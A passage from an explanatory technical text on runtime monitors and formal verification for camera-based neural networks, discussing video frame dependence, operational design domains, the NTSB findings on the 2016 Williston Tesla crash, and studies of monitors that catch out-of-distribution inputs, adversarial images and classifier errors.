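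Averages are a poor guide for video because neighbouring frames look alike. The 1,080 frames could all come from a single 36-second stretch of driving into a low sun. The 54 missed frames could come in one run of 1.8 seconds, in which a car at 120 km/h travels 60 metres. Engineers can reduce false alarms by making the system react only to three flagged frames in a row. If false alarms were independent from frame to frame, this would leave about one every nine hours, but a scene that causes one false alarm will probably cause several.

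The same dependence makes q hard to estimate, because the sampling formula given earlier assumes independent draws. An hour of video contains many frames, but they may show only a few different situations.

The errors a monitor can make depend on how the analyst wrote P. If P consists of confidence thresholds, feature ranges or limits on reconstruction error, the monitor can check it exactly with a simple calculation. It then has no misses or false alarms with respect to P, and its alarm rate is q. If a generator defines P, the monitor has to search for a latent vector that reproduces the image, as in the coverage test described earlier. A failed search can cause a false alarm but never a miss.

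When P covers only small neighbourhoods of known images, the check is easy, but almost every new photograph fails it, so the share q is close to 100% and the bound is useless. The monitor misses inputs outside P mainly when P describes the world, as in "the lens is clean and the sun is not in view", because it has to infer whether P holds from pixels or other sensors.

### Which excluded inputs can occur

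Some excluded inputs never occur, so excluding them adds nothing to q. In the head-injury example, no patient belongs to two age groups. Most of the pixel arrays that a verifier searches also never occur in practice, because a working camera pointed at a road doesn't produce pure static.

How often glare occurs depends on the route, the season and the time of day. An estimate of q from summer driving at noon is of little use for predicting q on a winter commute towards the sunrise.

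Sensor faults are rarer, but they persist. If one car in a hundred has a camera that delivers only white frames, q is 1% for the fleet and 100% for that car. A fleet-wide bound of 1% is correct, but it does not reflect the risk to the people in that car.

Neither q nor m applies to an attacker, who can look for an input outside P that the monitor misses. To rule this out, an analyst needs a monitor that checks P exactly or a proof about the monitor itself.

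*Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning* (Dario, Chenevier and colleagues, 2026) approaches the same problem through the fault categories that safety engineers use: faults in the system's interaction with its surroundings, faults made during development, and physical faults. The paper calls any input that could make the network fail a "data threat". Many data threats cause no failure because the network handles them correctly, and some faults never show up in the input.

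### The crash near Williston

People often cite a fatal accident in Florida as an example of a camera failing in a bright scene. On May 7, 2016, a Tesla Model S with Autopilot on drove under a semitrailer crossing the highway near Williston, killing the car's driver. The Next Web (2016) quoted Tesla's explanation that neither Autopilot nor the driver noticed the white side of the trailer against a brightly lit sky, and DW's *Tesla admits first self-driving auto fatality* (2016) also attributed this explanation to the company.

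The official investigation, by the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), found a different explanation. According to *Collision Between a Car Operating With Automated Vehicle Control Systems* (2017), Tesla had not designed the system to identify a truck crossing the car's path, and the system did not identify this one. The collision-warning and emergency-braking functions were meant for vehicles ahead in the same lane. If the camera saw an object that it couldn't classify as a vehicle, the car would brake only if the radar detected the object too.

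This was a common limitation at the time. The US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) asked a dozen manufacturers and several suppliers about their emergency braking, and none had designed it to brake for crossing traffic in models up to 2016. NHTSA also tested a Tesla and a Mercedes on a track, and neither responded effectively to crossing vehicles.

The NTSB doesn't mention the trailer's colour or the sky in its findings or probable cause. It found that the weather was clear and the sun was high and behind the car, and a witness told investigators that glare was not a problem. This makes glare unlikely but doesn't rule out Tesla's account, because the sun would have lit the side of the trailer facing the car, and the trailer may have looked about as bright as the sky. The camera images recovered from the car came from an unrelated earlier event, so nobody can check what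 the camera recorded.

The NTSB found that the probable cause was the truck driver's failure to yield, combined with the car driver's inattention, which resulted from relying too much on the automation. Autopilot was active for 37 minutes of the trip and detected the driver's hands on the wheel for only 25 seconds of that time. The NTSB listed the system's design as a contributing factor because it let the driver disengage from driving for long periods and use the automation in ways that Tesla warned against in its guidance.

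Williston is a weak example of an ill-formed input because, even on Tesla's account, the camera's view contained a truck and so had a correct interpretation. The crash better illustrates an unenforced precondition. The owner's manual said that the steering function was for limited-access highways, which have ramps and no crossing traffic. The road near Williston had intersections and private driveways, but the software still let the driver switch Autopilot on.

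The NTSB pointed out that such systems can use the car's position and map data to determine whether a road is suitable, and recommended that manufacturers restrict automated control to the conditions for which they designed it. In 2019 another Tesla drove under a crossing semitrailer in Delray Beach, Florida. The NTSB again cited the company's failure to limit the system to those conditions.

### What a declared operating domain requires

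Engineers call these conditions the *operational design domain*. For a car, NTSB gives examples such as the type of road, location, clear lane markings, weather, speed and lighting. NHTSA's September 2016 policy included the concept as voluntary guidance, but the guidance applied mainly to cars that monitor the road themselves. Autopilot belonged to a lower level of automation, at which the driver must monitor the road. NTSB argued that the concept matters just as much at that level, because those systems have more limitations.

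The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) uses the same term for machine-learning components in aircraft. Dario and colleagues report that its definition covers the conditions under which a component is specifically designed to work as intended, including restrictions on environment, geography and time of day. They also cite EASA guidance recommending that developers specify the domain first and then collect or generate training data to represent it. This order matters for verification because if developers define the domain as whatever the training images show, any conditions missing from the images will also be missing from the domain, and nobody will notice.

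An operating domain is a precondition stated in terms of the physical world, such as "daylight, no fog, within three nautical miles of the runway". Such a condition is easy to state and to check with a clock, a weather report and satellite positioning, but verification requires a condition on pixels or features. Dario and colleagues describe work on camera-based landing that closes part of this gap. The aircraft's position determines where the runway should appear in the image, so limits on position become limits on the runway's place and shape in the image.

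One kind of monitor checks the operating domain, another checks whether the input resembles the training data, and a third looks for signs that the network is about to fail, for example in its internal activity or output. One kind alone isn't enough. If a camera delivers a white frame on a clear day, the weather and position both satisfy the operating domain, so a monitor that checks only those will raise no alarm. Conversely, a monitor trained on pictures may accept a foggy scene that the operating domain excludes.

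### A proof that depends on its monitor

Sometimes the monitor is a necessary part of the proof. *Towards Safety Verification of Direct Perception Neural Networks* (2019) studies a network that Audi developed to read camera images and output the next point for the car to steer towards. One property is that the network never outputs a point far to the left when the road bends to the right.

When the researchers started from all possible pixel values, the verifier always returned counterexamples, such as images without texture, that were so unlike real camera images that experts rejected them. They therefore analysed only the last few layers, starting from ranges of the features h₁(x), h₂(x) and so on that feed into those layers. They recorded the smallest and largest value of every feature over the training images and, where this wasn't enough, the smallest and largest difference between neighbouring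 features. An input x meets the precondition if, for every i,

lᵢ ≤ hᵢ(x) ≤ uᵢ and Lᵢ ≤ hᵢ₊₁(x) − hᵢ(x) ≤ Uᵢ.

The limits on differences between features exclude some of the unrealistic box corners discussed earlier. For 512 features, they add only 511 ranges, compared with 130,816 for all pairs. A small second network takes the same features as input and predicts whether the road bends to the right.

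The proof assumes that every image from the operating domain stays within these limits. Training images can't guarantee this, so a monitor checks each new image and warns if any value falls outside the limits. The proof doesn't apply to images that trigger this warning.

The researchers used data from one segment of the German A9 motorway, with variations in weather and lane. Under the assumption about ranges, they proved the property about steering far to the left. They couldn't prove that the network never suggests steering straight ahead when the road bends to the right, and they suspect the network itself is the reason. For some other conditions, such as traffic in the next lane, the second network did little better than chance. The last layers of a steering network contain little information that steering doesn't need, so conditions that depend on such information are hard to detect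 from those layers.

The monitor doesn't check whether the image shows a road, so it raises no alarm for a white frame whose features fall within the limits. The proof still guarantees that if the second network outputs "bends to the right" for that frame, the steering network won't suggest going far to the left. But the road in front of the camera may bend to the left, and then the guarantee is useless. The proof also doesn't cover pictures of right-hand bends that the second network fails to recognise, so the researchers claim only a statistical guarantee.

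Such a monitor needs a lot of data to avoid constant alarms. With 512 independent features, the earlier formula for ranges implies that it would take about 102,000 images to keep the share of new images that fall outside the ranges below 1%. Correlated features require fewer images, but consecutive video frames each add much less information than independent images.

### Unfamiliar inputs and wrong answers

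Many monitors are designed to catch a network's errors by detecting unfamiliar inputs. Guérin, Delmas and colleagues (2022) argue in *Out-Of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need* that the unfamiliar inputs and the inputs a network gets wrong are different sets. A network can label an unfamiliar image correctly or mislabel one that looks just like its training data.

They illustrate the point with a CIFAR-10 classifier and artificially brightened test images.

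| Brightness factor | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| 1 (original) | 93.7% |
| 2 | 80.4% |
| 3 | 55.2% |
| 4 | 37.9% |

These numbers don't determine where "out of distribution" begins. Suppose someone draws the line at factor 2 and builds a monitor that separates original from brightened images perfectly. Given 1,000 images of each kind, the monitor rejects all the brightened ones, although the classifier labels 804 of them correctly, and accepts all the originals, including 63 that the classifier gets wrong. It therefore catches only 196 of the classifier's 259 errors.

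Guérin and colleagues recommend judging monitors by how well they catch a network's errors. The inputs to reject then depend on the network, because different networks make different mistakes. The researchers tested six monitors on 27 collections of out-of-distribution images with two network designs. They concluded that excellent results at spotting unfamiliar images can give a false impression of safety and don't identify the best monitor for catching errors. They also found that monitors improve if their developers first remove the training images that the network misclassifies.

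Part of this conflict disappears for ill-formed inputs. No label is correct for a white frame, so rejecting it never discards a correct classification. Guérin and colleagues make the same point about images from unseen classes. The other half of their argument still applies, because rejecting every white frame and all static does not catch the photographs that the network misclassifies.

Errors still need to be caught after a property has been proved. If the property is local robustness, an input inside P has a stable label, but the proof doesn't guarantee that the label is correct when the input is a new photograph. A car may therefore need one monitor to check whether inputs are inside P and another to detect errors.

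### A monitor that compares concepts

In *Debugging and Runtime Analysis of Neural Networks with VLMs (A Case Study)*, Hu, Gopinath and colleagues (2025) used the concept scores described earlier to build a monitor for errors and attacks. They worked with the same classifier, photographs and type of linear map to CLIP as Mangal and colleagues.

For each image, the method compares every pair of the 18 concepts and records the results in an 18-by-18 grid. The cell for "metallic" and "ears", for example, contains 1 if "metallic" is stronger and 0 if it isn't. Before deployment, the method builds two reference grids for every class. One summarises images that the classifier labelled correctly, and the other summarises altered or misclassified images that received the same label. A cell in a reference grid is 1 if at least 60% of the images in the group have a 1 in that cell.

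When a new image arrives, the monitor measures its similarity to each reference grid by

overlap = (cells that are 1 in both grids) / (cells that are 1 in at least one).

It flags the image if it overlaps more with the grid of bad examples. The check is quick because CLIP doesn't have to run during use.

Hu and colleagues tested the monitor on ordinary photographs and on photographs altered by standard attacks (PGD, FAB and FGSM) with a radius of 8/255.

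| What the monitor should catch | Caught | False alarms |
|---|---|---|
| PGD attack, L∞ | 67.8% | 20.8% |
| FAB attack, L∞ | 68.3% | 5.0% |
| FGSM attack, L∞ | 74.0% | 5.7% |
| Mixture of attacks | 63.1% | 15.3% |
| PGD attack, L2 | 9.7% | 8.3% |
| Unaltered photographs that the classifier gets wrong | 16.3% | 4.9% |

The 9.7% matters little because the classifier still labels 96.3% of those images correctly. Guérin and colleagues distinguish between images that are altered and images that lead to errors. Under the L∞ version of the same attack, the monitor misses a third of the images, and all of these are errors because the classifier's accuracy is 0%.

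The monitor's 16.3% detection rate for misclassified images is a more serious weakness. The classifier gets 163 of the 5,000 test images wrong, an error rate of 3.3%. If the measured rates held for the whole test set, the monitor would catch about 27 of these errors and reject about 237 correct answers. The error rate among the remaining images would still be 2.9%.

Hu and colleagues summarise their results as roughly 80% accuracy for both attacks and misclassifications. The figures for single classes are closer to that claim. For images labelled "truck", for instance, the monitor caught 80% of the errors and passed 61% of the correct answers. But every class has a detection rate of at least 50%, so the overall 16.3% can't be an average of these rates and must come from a separate calculation. The class figures also rest on very few cases, because the evaluation used a quarter of the misclassified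 images, or about 41 across ten classes.

The results for attacks are probably optimistic too. The reference grids came from the same kinds of attack as the test images, and the attacks targeted only the classifier. An attacker who knows about the monitor could search for a change that defeats both. Hu and colleagues tested altered and misclassified photographs, so we can't infer from their results how the monitor would treat static or a blank frame. For meaningless images, the best evidence so far is the comparison with human judges described earlier, in which both automatic validators missed most of the invalid images.

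### Requirements for frames that show nothing

Besides excluding ill-formed inputs, an analyst can require the network to respond to them in a particular way, such as by outputting "reject" or keeping its confidence low. As discussed earlier, no general precondition picks out images that show nothing, but some kinds of ill-formed input are easy to describe, and these are often the ones that hardware faults produce.

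A frame of a single brightness b is an example. Its precondition is that every pixel equals b, with b between 0 and 1. In the 2 by 2 classifier, such a frame has a truck score of 3b, a cat score of b and a ship score of 2b, so the confidence in "truck" is

1 / (1 + exp(−b) + exp(−2b)).

The confidence stays at or below 0.5 as long as the brightness b is at most 0.48, so bright frames violate the requirement "confidence at most 0.5 on uniform frames" while dark ones meet it. The verifier searches only over b, however many pixels the camera has. Analysts can write similar preconditions for dead rows of pixels or for an image that is black on one side.

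Real faults are rarely perfectly uniform, so the analyst may want to cover small variations as well. Suppose a verifier can establish that the score of class k never exceeds the score of class j by more than Uₖⱼ anywhere in a neighbourhood. The confidence in class k then satisfies

confidence ≤ 1 / (1 + Σ exp(−Uₖⱼ)), summed over all j ≠ k.

If each pixel of a mid-grey frame can vary by up to 0.1, the toy classifier's score for "truck" can exceed its score for "ship" by at most 1.2 and its score for "cat" by at most 1.6. Its confidence in "truck" is therefore at most 0.67. The bounds for "cat" and "ship" are lower, so no change within this range can make the classifier more than 67% confident in any class.

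Bitterwolf, Meinke and Hein used this idea in *Certifiably Adversarially Robust Detection of Out-of-Distribution Data* (2020), training networks to keep such a bound low around out-of-distribution images. To avoid losing accuracy, they later proposed combining an ordinary classifier with a separate detector whose behaviour they could certify. Like local robustness guarantees, these guarantees hold around particular images, so they don't cover every image that shows nothing.

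Abu Zaid and colleagues tried to cover a whole region of unusual inputs with VeriFlow. To check that a digit classifier isn't overconfident where it has seen little or no training data, they tested whether its confidence stays below 8, on the scale described earlier, whenever it outputs "0" or "9". The classifier was highly confident on the inputs the verifier returned, which were noise without the flow and odd but recognisable digits with it.

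Which region the verifier searched is unclear, because Abu Zaid and colleagues describe it in one place as the outer part of the distribution, between the most typical 90% and the final 1%, and in another as the most typical 1%. The difference matters because a classifier should be confident about typical digits. Even the outer part is a doubtful choice for this requirement, since the counterexamples were readable and Abu Zaid and colleagues call the labels reasonable. It is debatable whether a classifier should have low confidence in an unusual 9, as it clearly should for static.

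An outer region is also harder to encode for a solver than an inner one. The inner region is the L1 ball described earlier, which is convex. The outer region is a larger ball with a smaller one removed from its middle, which is not convex, so the solver has to consider the positive and negative cases of each latent coordinate separately.

The opposite approach is to start from the inputs that the network accepts and show that they all lie near real pictures. Suppose the toy classifier accepts an image as a truck only if "truck" leads both other labels by at least 3. The scores then imply that every accepted image has

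x₁ ≥ 0.5, x₂ ≥ 0.67 and x₃ ≤ 0.5,

where x₁ and x₂ are the top two pixels and x₃ is the bottom left one. This proves that the classifier rejects every uniform frame, since no single brightness satisfies both x₂ ≥ 0.67 and x₃ ≤ 0.5. It also rejects the truck at half brightness, whose lead is only 2. The bottom right pixel can still have any value, so the image (1, 1, 0, 1) passes although it isn't a truck.

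*Provably Bounding Neural Network Preimages* (Kotha, Brix and colleagues, 2023) presents INVPROP, a method that computes bounds of this kind for real networks. It finds a region with flat sides that is certain to contain every input with a given output. The preimage boxes of Marzari and colleagues instead lie inside the set of such inputs, so the network may also accept inputs outside the boxes. The outer bound does not require defining meaningless images, but it helps only if it is tight. With thousands of pixels, even a region that excludes most of the input space can contain many images of static.

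The system must still respond after it rejects a frame. A car could slow down, rely on its radar or hand control back to the driver, and each can cause harm if done too often or at the wrong moment. In 2016, Autopilot would stop the car in its lane if the driver ignored repeated warnings. Christopher Hart, an NTSB board member, called such designs "very troubling", because stopping in a lane of a fast road makes a serious collision much more likely.
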